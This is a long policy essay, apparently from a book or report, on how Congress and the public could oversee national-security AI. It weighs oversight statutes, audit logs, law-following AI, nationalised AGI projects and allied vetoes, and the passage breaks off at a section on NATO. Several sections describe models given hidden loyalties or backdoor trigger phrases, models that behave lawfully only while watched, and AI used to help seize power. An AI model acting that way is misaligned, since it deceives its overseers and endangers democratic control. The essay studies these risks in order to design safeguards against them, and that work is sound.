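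Engineers call a device a black box if nobody can see how it works inside. Classified decisions are a black box to the public and to most of Congress. Many AI systems are black boxes even to their users and programmers, who cannot trace how a model reached a recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in classified work, even the few people cleared to review a decision may be unable to find out why the system recommended it.

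Suppose a military model studies months of drone footage and marks a farmhouse as a militia's command post. An officer approves a strike, which kills a family. In Just Security, Deeks describes four kinds of question that AI makes harder, and a legislator with access to the file would meet all of them:

- Was the strike lawful? The military's lawyers had to judge whether the officer took enough care to avoid civilians, but they may not know what data a contractor used to train the model.
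- Was it a sound decision? The officer can show how confident the model was, but not what in the footage made it so.
- Who was at fault? The officer relied on the model, the military relied on the contractor's tests, and the contractor relied on the military's footage.
- Will the government justify itself? Officials can withhold the footage as classified, and add truthfully that nobody knows exactly why the model chose that farmhouse.

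Deeks argues that Congress may not know that AI contributed to a failure, and so may not know which failures to investigate. Patel (2025) highlights this point in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book for Lawfare.

Human judgement is also opaque. An intelligence analyst often cannot explain a hunch, and may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with it. Investigators can rerun a model on the same footage, changing one detail at a time to see when its answer changes, which they cannot do with an analyst's memory. This works only if the agency has kept the exact version of the model and all its inputs, and gives investigators access to both. Much of the opacity that worries Deeks is therefore a problem of access, which Congress could address.

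### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks would mostly adapt procedures that Congress already uses, because legislators agree on procedure more easily than on substance. Her main proposal is a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law of covert action. In a lecture described by Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, she suggested that the president should have to approve such uses personally. She also wants Congress to:

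- require reports on how agencies use AI, as it does for offensive cyber operations;
- require prompt notice of certain decisions involving AI, on the model of the War Powers Resolution;
- keep AI out of nuclear command and control;
- create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent expert staff.

Deeks would have executive agencies review high-risk AI tools together before using them. She would also seek help from outside the usual overseers, from technology companies, state governments and foreign allies.

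Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks reports to Congress would be an improvement. But she points out that the laws Deeks uses as models assume separate events, such as an operation or a deployment of troops. An AI system that supports a battlefield commander may produce recommendations day and night. Nobody could notify Congress of them all, and Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information if they had it.

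Her objection is sound, but Congress could ask for notice of a different event, such as when an agency first lets a model propose targets or replaces one model with another. It could leave the individual recommendations for later inspection.

Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies, because the companies want to sell to them. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon partly supports her view. The company did resist, but this changed very little because OpenAI took its place.

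Patel's suggestions concern the overseers inside government. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and she wants them to publish unclassified summaries. She notes that the government has managed to release FISA Court opinions about programmes it once hid entirely. She also wants Congress to set minimum staffing for the offices that protect privacy and civil liberties, because the administration was cutting them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Deeks treats as a possible model for an expert AI board, was down to one member.

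### Legislators' staff and the laboratories

Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the reasons Congress struggles to oversee national security even without AI. Congress made the problem worse in 1995 by closing its Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 advised members on science. A laboratory can pay AI researchers many times what a committee can, and can let them experiment every day with a model that committee staff may know only from a briefing.

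The laboratories also move faster. In one summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and had Astra ready to follow it. A committee that received one report a year could be studying a model the agencies had already replaced.

Legislators do not need to know everything engineers know to oversee AI. Congress oversees nuclear submarines without designing reactors, and its members can decide whether the FBI may run a model over Americans' messages without understanding the model's weights. They need more technical help to judge whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether it will refuse an illegal order. Independent testers need to check both. The Commerce Department's testing centre could have done some of this work for Congress, but it was small and had stopped publishing its findings.

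### When a programme needs fewer people

Overseers have often depended on people inside a programme. In 2004 James Comey and other officials forced changes to Stellar Wind by preparing to resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse, resign or leak. If AI systems did the work, a leader would need only the systems and the few people who controlled them. The authors describe three ways this could happen:

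- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president might do this in part of the army or the civil service.
- Someone who builds or trains a model could give it a hidden loyalty. It would seem neutral in tests, and if it helped to train later models, it might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have exclusive access to a very capable model, for example because a laboratory had not released it. They could use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

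As a rough calculation, if each person who understands a secret programme had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others, 3,000 such people would create about a 95 per cent chance of exposure within a year. With 40 people, the chance would be about 4 per cent. The true odds would depend on who the people were, and leaders can choose 40 people for their loyalty, which would lower the risk of exposure. But a large workforce does not guarantee thousands of possible witnesses. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers, for example, did not know what they were building.

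The history of American intelligence also suggests that human conscience is a weaker check than this argument implies. FBI officials ran COINTELPRO for 15 years, and CIA officers opened letters for even longer, knowing it was illegal. Neither programme met much resistance from its own staff, so AI would not have removed much.

But people are more likely to refuse an order to shoot protesters or ignore an election than an order to open letters, so obedient machines would make the biggest difference when the orders are extreme. Some experimental evidence also suggests that models obey where people would not. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) found that language models followed instructions to cheat in a game far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but did not reliably end it.

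In 2026 an AI model can replace an analyst much more easily than it can replace an infantry soldier, so a president who wanted to use force at home would still need a lot of people. A secret programme of surveillance or hacking would need fewer people, because most of its work is already done on computers.

### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies a similar argument to the laboratories themselves in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He estimates that laboratories typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after developing it. He expects the first developer of AGI to wait longer, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. Meanwhile, they could use the system to build more capable ones.

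He thinks they would tell the president anyway. If they did not and an employee spoke out, the president might shut the project down. If the president had been involved from the start, he would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor.

Kokotajlo argues on safety grounds that only a few dozen people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has comparable equations for predicting a trained model's goals. He also argues that even if the system worked as intended, the people who controlled it could use it to take over the government, or might refuse to give up control because they feared prosecution for risks they had taken.

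He once thought that secrecy was safer because announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects China to find out what the public does not, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. He would keep the model weights secret to stop terrorists from using them, but would have developers:

- publish their best internal test results once their models passed a set level;
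- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally;
- publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without permission.

These measures would leave the same few people making the decisions, as AI Futures Project acknowledges, but many more people could challenge those decisions. One drawback is that announcing a laboratory's achievements could show a rival American company what to attempt next, although China's spies may already know about them. A commenter on the forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that one isolated developer could leap ahead unnoticed, because they expect too much competition, though the number of competing projects could fall.

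The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI warned the public about Astra's cyber abilities almost four weeks before it began releasing the model, so secrecy is not inevitable, but the company chose what to disclose and when. Kokotajlo's expectation that the White House would be drawn in looks right, now that the NSA helps review unreleased models under rules the public cannot read.

### Logs that overseers could read

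AI could also make secret programmes easier to oversee. An official can give a spoken order that leaves no trace, but a model works through a computer, which can record every instruction it receives, every file it opens and every action it takes. Overseers could then use AI to read the records. Senate staff took about three years to work through six million pages on the CIA's interrogations, and a model could probably find the important pages in days.

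OpenAI endorses this idea in its principles for national security work. It says high-risk uses should be open to government overseers with enough authority and expertise, supported where necessary by audit logs and AI tools. It also promises to help legislators and courts learn to use AI for oversight. However, it admits that its own ability to see sensitive work may be limited.

So far there is better evidence that logs can help trace what AI agents did than that overseers will get to use them. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In September 2025 the House of Representatives began offering Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to thousands of its staff. Copilot may help them with ordinary documents, but it does not give them access to an agency's classified logs.

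AI can only search records that exist, and the agency that runs a system decides what it records. For years, the FBI did not log searches made through a menu that its staff used to read Americans' messages, so no AI could find those searches now. An agency usually stores its own records too, so it can destroy them. In 2005 a senior CIA officer had 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed, and no one was prosecuted. Officials who want no record can also avoid the official system. In March 2025 senior members of the Trump administration discussed strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat whose messages were set to disappear.

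A log would be more trustworthy if an inspector general or a congressional committee received its own copy as the system wrote it, and the agency could not alter that copy. Software can do this cheaply. Getting a president to accept it would be harder, since CIA staff searched the Senate's files even on a network they had agreed to leave alone. Overseers would also need a model from a different developer, because a model's hidden loyalty could affect its report on itself.

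### Data centres are hard to hide

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and neighbours notice them. Two outside groups have monitored such sites without any government agency having to declassify information. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, photographed xAI's Memphis site from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, though the company had applied for permits for 15. Epoch AI, a research group, has since used satellite images and building permits to track large AI data centres across the United States.

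This is good evidence that a state could not easily build a giant secret AI programme from scratch, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the buildings. A photograph can show how many turbines a site has, but not whether its chips are answering customers, training a new model or searching a foreign network for flaws. Albert Engel had the same difficulty when he visited Oak Ridge.

A secret programme may not need its own site either. Once a laboratory has trained a model, an agency can run copies of it on far fewer computers than training required, perhaps in a classified section of an existing data centre. Elected bodies could learn more by requiring the owners of large data centres to report who uses them and for what kind of work, though the owners might know little about a classified customer beyond its identity.

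### Models that refuse unlawful orders

The most ambitious reply is O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's (2025) proposal, in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, that AI agents with coercive government powers should refuse to break a core set of laws, including the Constitution and criminal law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which do whatever their principal asks. Soldiers ordered by a president to assassinate a rival would have a legal duty to refuse and a fear of prison, but an AI henchman would have neither.

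Agency law has long held that someone who acts for another person keeps his own duty to obey the law, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains. AI systems currently have no legal duties, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law treat them as actors with duties but not necessarily rights. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds serious difficulties in designing sanctions for AI agents, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets. Because punishment would not enforce those duties well, an agent would have to be disposed to comply without it.

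AI companies already train models to refuse some orders. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution also compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars its models from helping with war crimes, genocide and certain other grave harms in every deployment.

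Refusals by AI systems have a better democratic claim when they are based on law than when they are based on a company's values. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that elected legislators make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises the related concern that if the company taught models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

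But the law is often unclear in secret programmes, and somebody must tell the model what it means. Jack Goldsmith objected to the Justice Department's first opinion on Stellar Wind, but a model trained to accept that opinion would have carried on collecting data. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees not to advance legal positions that contradict his or the attorney general's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan recognise that a president might claim the same authority over a model's reading of the law, though they think there are good arguments against that claim.

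Models do not always follow their training, as OpenAI found with the planned successor to Astra. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry that a model might behave lawfully only while someone is watching, or might contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its limits.

The people who control the training can also easily change those limits. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution, and the blogger thezvi complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company does not address who is in charge of amending it. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and Claude Gov, which it made for national security agencies, is probably one of them. The government can also put pressure on suppliers. The D.C. Circuit treated restrictions trained into Claude as a form of manipulation,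 so a supplier that trains a model to refuse officials now takes a legal risk.

Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the refusals itself. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the executive first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The value of that proof would depend on how much access the testers had to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

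## Would a nationalised AGI project be more accountable than private laboratories?

The auditors who found the hidden aim in Anthropic's model had access to its weights and training data. A state that owned its laboratories could give its overseers the same access, and in 2026 politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump suggested that the public should own part of the AI industry. Such proposals are often called nationalisation, but they differ widely. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes all of them, separates "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Democratic control also depends on who commands the models and what Congress must approve.

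### Four arrangements

If the government owns a minority of a company's shares, the company still owns its models and its managers still decide how to use them. Congress must approve any new money to buy the shares, and only Congress can take them through a tax. The law is less clear if a company donates the shares, or if a president obtains them with money that Congress approved for something else.

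Regulation with directed access also leaves the models with the company. Officials can order it to hand over a model for testing, serve an agency first or hold back a release, but the company decides everything else. Officials can't give such orders routinely until Congress passes a law. Until then they rely on cooperation and older laws, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article, cites Reuters reporting that before the midterms, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

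In a government-led consortium, laboratories pool chips and staff in a joint venture, and a government office sets the venture's aims by contract. The venture or its members own the models, and the government directs the shared work. Each company keeps its other products and could, in theory, leave. Congress has to approve the funding and might also have to exempt the partners from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can combine.

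In a centralised project under state command, the government owns the weights and the president's appointees decide how to use them. No private laboratory competes with it. Congress has to fund the project, and taking the companies against their owners' wishes would probably also require a law. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority from Congress to do so, and he gave the mills back.

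A president might be able to largely centralise AGI development without the government owning any laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Officials who directed enough computing power to a government project could leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

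### The case for public control

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state AGI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the United States would form a coalition of democracies. He expected this by 2027 or 2028.

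One of his reasons was that he thought a start-up had no hope of keeping its models from Chinese spies. A RAND Corporation report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites partly supports him. It found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government can help with security without owning the companies, as the Pentagon already does when it vets private contractors and protects secrets at their sites. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project even though the government ran it.

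Aschenbrenner also wanted a "sane chain of command" in place of "random CEOs". His argument relies on institutions outside the project to hold it accountable. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his reassurance that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". The country did keep its elections and courts, but these checks did not stop the CIA from illegally opening letters for two decades, and a decisive AI capability might do its damage in less time.

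The scale of his plan is more reassuring. Officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb in the army's budget, but nobody could hide trillions of dollars that way, so Congress would have to vote on the project openly. However, the laboratories have already built large data centres with private money, and a president who commandeered those data centres would need far less money from Congress.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Despite the name, the plan resembled a consortium. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the executive broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. Congress would at least have approved the effort in public, which it never did for the Manhattan Project. But long contracts would have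 weakened Congress's control, because officials would not have needed its permission again each year.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covered the Snowden files for *The Guardian*, argues for public ownership from the left. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Some researchers inside the laboratories predict that AI may kill everyone, and people outside cannot tell whether the danger is real or the prediction is meant to inflate a share price. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful. His broader complaint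 is reasonable, because a company should not have the main say over when its own regulator may act.

Public ownership would not fix the lack of information among voters that Ackerman describes. The NSA is a government agency, yet it secretly collected Americans' telephone records for years, and voters learned of the programme from a contractor's leak.

Still, nationalisation would bring frontier AI under laws that do not apply to private companies in the same way. The First and Fourth Amendments restrain the government but generally not private companies. Federal agencies are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, inspectors general and congressional auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year, and that these become public within 60 days, except for parts that would endanger national security. Laboratories have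 no comparable duty to report to their shareholders or to voters.

Kim, in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*, offers a more encouraging precedent than the atomic bomb. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for government factories and a dam at Muscle Shoals. Congress rejected the offer and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that still sells electricity. Legislators debated the choice openly, and customers could see what they were getting. But the authority's independence depends on the president. In 2025 Trump dismissed enough of its directors to leave the board without a quorum.

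### Comparing one project with several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later helped to write the paper on AI-enabled coups, examined how merging the West's AGI projects would affect racing, the concentration of power and security against theft.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, a race that can lead them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson thought the gain might be modest, because regulation could slow the race too, and because competition sometimes improves safety by giving companies a reason to examine each other's systems. They found the effect on the race with China harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising its own effort, a large bureaucracy might be slow, and politicians who had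 justified the merger as a way to beat China might refuse to pause at the critical moment.

They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, for these reasons:

- A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct.
- It would have little commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
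- It would work more closely with the government. A president has limited time for several laboratories but could follow one project closely, and the two would become less independent of each other.

Rules could reduce this concentration, for example by requiring the project to license its models to many companies, publish its risk assessments and stay out of the media and political lobbying. But officials can repeal a rule, whereas a company that faces competitors has to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

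A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better security help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it were big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined.

They concluded that centralising was probably worse because it would concentrate power, and stressed how unsure they were. They could be wrong if several laboratories cannot keep their weights safe, if regulation fails to slow the race, or if the dangers of runaway AI outweigh those of dictatorship. A later Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, favoured a government-led project.

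The events of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors might not stop. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulators could restrain this sort of race, but Congress had not done so. On the other hand, Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted from Claude because Anthropic was separate enough from the government to refuse, talk to the press and sue. The director of a state laboratory who objected to the same contract terms could have resigned, but probably could not have sued the defence secretary over them or published the emails.

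Some people support centralisation because they think it will happen anyway, as training becomes too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson answer that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. They add that the government can be closely involved through contracts without merging the developers.

### Why opponents distrust a state project

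In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. A country would race because it thought the winner would gain overwhelming power. If that is true, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack before the race ends, haste makes it more likely that people lose control of the system, and those who do control it could overpower their own country's institutions. A private laboratory could also overpower those institutions, but a state project would already have an army, a police force and the legal power to keep its work secret.

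Thierer's objection is more general. He thinks officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical methods to support, and that markets make such choices better by trying many things at once. He also sees a threat to free speech. He thinks taxes and regulations that apply to everyone would address concerns about AI better. Thierer is mostly concerned with innovation, and a voter might accept slower progress in exchange for more control. But his argument also matters for accountability, since people who distrust one company's model can currently use another's.

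LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, warning that nationalisation would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He was referring to surveillance and a system that ranks citizens by their behaviour. In November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to censor opinions. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected Democratic senator, had campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown, but he presented it as a safety measure.

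Sacks is right that a government that controls an AI model could shape what millions of people read. He was less worried when his own side used such power. The day after the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, he defended the administration and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The letter also weakens his case for private ownership as a protection, because the government removed both models from public use without owning any part of the company.

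### What a safer state project would require

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and asked what a state project would need if a government built one, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She answers that it would need rules for reporting danger, procedures for pausing, a board, auditors, a division for foreign crises, research into verifying treaties, and limits on AI that does the project's own research.

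The board would have the most power. Its members would be civilians with technical knowledge of AI's catastrophic risks, and an act of Congress would give their decisions legal force. The staff would have to present a safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using it internally and before connecting it to new systems or data. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority vote.

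She also wants any technician who suspects an imminent danger to be able to halt a training run at once, as Toyota workers can stop a production line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. Employees with other concerns could take them anonymously to an independent panel through a representative. The president could also order a halt.

The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have stronger legal powers than its closest precedents. One of these, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. It can inspect nuclear weapons sites, but the Department of Energy can reject its advice. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board a veto. She also suggests a special inspector general with the expertise to audit the project.

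These measures would do a lot for safety but less for democratic control. The board would decide whether a model was safe to train or use, while the executive would decide what to use it for. A reliable model used to read every citizen's messages could pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the danger of concentrated power but leaves it outside the scope of her paper. Her auditors would also be as vulnerable to dismissal as the inspectors general Trump fired in January 2025.

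*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for this, because it lets one person order an attack without anyone else's consent.

### Sharing the profits of AI companies

Trump told *Time* on 28 September that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked whether the government might take shares in them, he said, "I might." The main American proposals of 2026 were for the government to take such shares.

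Sanders announced the most ambitious proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June. It would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. He argued that the companies had built their models from humanity's books, art and conversations, so the public should share the proceeds. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education and housing.

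Trump said the same week that the American public could become "a partner with the companies", and that his economic views were not far from Sanders's. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that White House officials had discussed the idea for over a year with Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, would donate shares to a fund that paid dividends to households. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), Altman suggested in July that every leading AI company contribute 5 per cent. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

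Mike Masnick's Techdirt opinion article, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), quotes an estimate that 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion. That is roughly $125 for each American. Masnick sees the offer of this stake as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the company. OpenAI reportedly wanted to reduce political pressure in Washington, which gives his suspicion some support.

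A share in the profits gives voters little say over the models, because votes in a company depend on the class of share. In the earlier example, a founder has 13 shares with ten votes each, and there are 87 ordinary shares with one vote each. If the company issued 100 ordinary shares to a public fund, the fund would own half the company but have only 100 of its 317 votes, or about 32 per cent. The founder would still have 41 per cent. At Anthropic, the co-founders would keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many ordinary shares the public owned, unless the law that created the fund also changed the voting rules.

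If the president appointed the managers who cast the fund's votes, a larger stake would mainly give the president more power. Citizens would receive a dividend, but they would not learn what the company had built or be able to refuse it.

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little control a shareholding can bring. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the company, with no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to Intel's announcement, the government also has no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stake may be an excellent investment, since Trump says it has made about $60 billion, but a similar stake in a laboratory would fail all four tests.

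A golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, gives more control. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. While Trump is in office, the company's charter gives the veto to him by name, or to someone he chooses. A golden share in an AI company could protect the public if an independent commission held it and had to publish its reasons, but if a president held it, the White House and the company would have another way to deal with each other privately.

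### Stakes taken without Congress

By late 2026 the federal government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven called this a "completely improvised attempt to build a portfolio, unofficially, without legislation". Earlier administrations had also bought stakes in companies, but usually in a war or crisis and with approval from Congress, as in the 2008 bank rescue. The government bought its Intel stake largely with money that Congress had approved as grants for chip production, and Congress had not voted to make the government a shareholder.

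Supporters say that such deals secure vital supplies and give taxpayers something for their money. But the government also regulates these companies and buys from them. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. If the Treasury owned part of OpenAI, a long pause in training would reduce the value of a public asset, and officials would have a new reason to let the company continue training.

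In November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI. The day before, Nvidia's board had restored Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after dismissing him. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for him. Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House denied any conflict of interest and said outside institutions managed his investments. If the reports are accurate, the president influenced who ran a company in which the government had no stake. A public stake would have given him more influence over the company without giving Congress any.

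### Scoring the four arrangements

The table compares each arrangement with the private laboratories of late 2026.

| Arrangement | Know | Authorise | Stop or reverse | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority public shareholding | No better: an ordinary shareholder learns only what other investors learn | Slightly better if Congress creates the stake by law, though it would be approving an investment and not a model | No better: a small stake cannot outvote the founders | Slightly worse: punishing the company would cost the government money |
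| Regulation with directed access | Better: officials can test unreleased models, and companies can complain in public | Better under a specific law, but no better under a president's order alone | Better: officials can block a release, and a court can review their decision | Better: courts can fine companies, and voters can judge officials who publish their decisions |
| Government-led consortium | Mixed: committees see contracts and budgets, but fewer independent rivals remain | Better: Congress votes the money, though broad contracts leave most choices to officials | Slightly better: Congress can end the funding, but the partners can continue with private money | Mixed: officials answer to Congress, but they and the companies can blame each other |
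| Centralised project under state command | Worse for voters, who may never use the models, but better for a committee with a right to the files | Better if Congress debates the project openly, but no better if officials rely on old emergency powers | Better on paper: Congress can refuse money, but the project's leaders might be able to ignore it | Better on paper: voters can remove a president, but only for decisions they hear about |

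Regulation is the most accountable option because it gives officials power over the companies while leaving people outside the government who can object. It requires Congress to pass a law and officials to have enough expertise to enforce it.

### When a state project would be the better choice

The scores for a centralised project vary so much because they depend on whether Congress and the courts can check the executive. If they can, state ownership has the great advantage of giving legislators a power to stop the project that they don't have over private laboratories. A public project needs public money, normally every year, so either chamber of Congress could stop it by declining to pass the next budget, without having to overcome a president's veto.

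Officials could escape Congress's control of the budget by signing long contracts, or by selling the project's AI services and spending the proceeds. The Iran-Contra affair showed that a White House can fund its policies with money Congress did not approve. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a project's right to earn money, which would protect both that control and private competitors.

The courts could also protect democratic control, but only if someone brings a case. The steel companies could sue Truman at once because he had announced the seizure and they wanted their mills back. If AI companies agreed to a secret merger in return for contracts and legal protection, they would have no reason to sue, and citizens who did not know about it could not challenge it. Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger might therefore be harder to challenge than an open seizure.

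In 2026 these checks were too weak to make a centralised project a safe choice. The administration kept its framework for reviewing models secret, the independent surveillance watchdog had one member, and Congress did not ask for more information when Hegseth sent it incomplete notices about Anthropic. The new Democratic majorities may be more demanding from January 2027, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's shareholdings. But a project that relied on an active Congress for oversight would still exist under a more obedient one.

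A nationalised project would also be hard to undo. A country that begins with one may be unable to restore competition, because the officials in charge of the most capable AI would have to agree to give it up. If the country begins with regulated private laboratories instead, it can still nationalise them later if regulation fails.

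## What say would allied democracies have?

Amodei's coalition would include many democracies. But if the United States gained a decisive advantage, its allies' say over it would depend only on American promises and their own bargaining power, as it did with the atomic bomb.

### The veto Britain had and lost

On 19 August 1943 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, signed the secret Quebec Agreement. British scientists had helped to convince the Americans that an atomic bomb was possible, but the American project was now far larger than the British one, and the Americans had begun to withhold information. Under the agreement the two countries would share their work again, and neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent.

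Britain therefore had a veto over a decisive American weapon. Churchill agreed to its use against Japan in early July 1945 without asking his cabinet, and a British field marshal recorded the consent at a meeting in Washington on 4 July. The next day Britons voted in the general election that removed Churchill from office, and hardly any of them knew what he had approved. An ally's veto gives its voters a say only if they can hold their government to account for how it uses that veto.

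The veto was fragile because Roosevelt had granted it without telling Congress. When Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, almost none of its members knew about the agreement. Senior senators found out in 1947 and were angry that another country could block the use of American weapons. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical information. By then Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, had started a British bomb program with the approval of a handful of ministers. His government did not tell the House of Commons until May 1948, when it gave a short answer to a planned question.

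Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made Americans keener to pool research. Congress amended the 1946 Act so that the government could share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own. Cooperation now had Congress's open approval, and it has lasted ever since. But Britain had to build its own bomb to regain full cooperation, and it never recovered its veto over the use of American bombs.

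### Consultation in NATO

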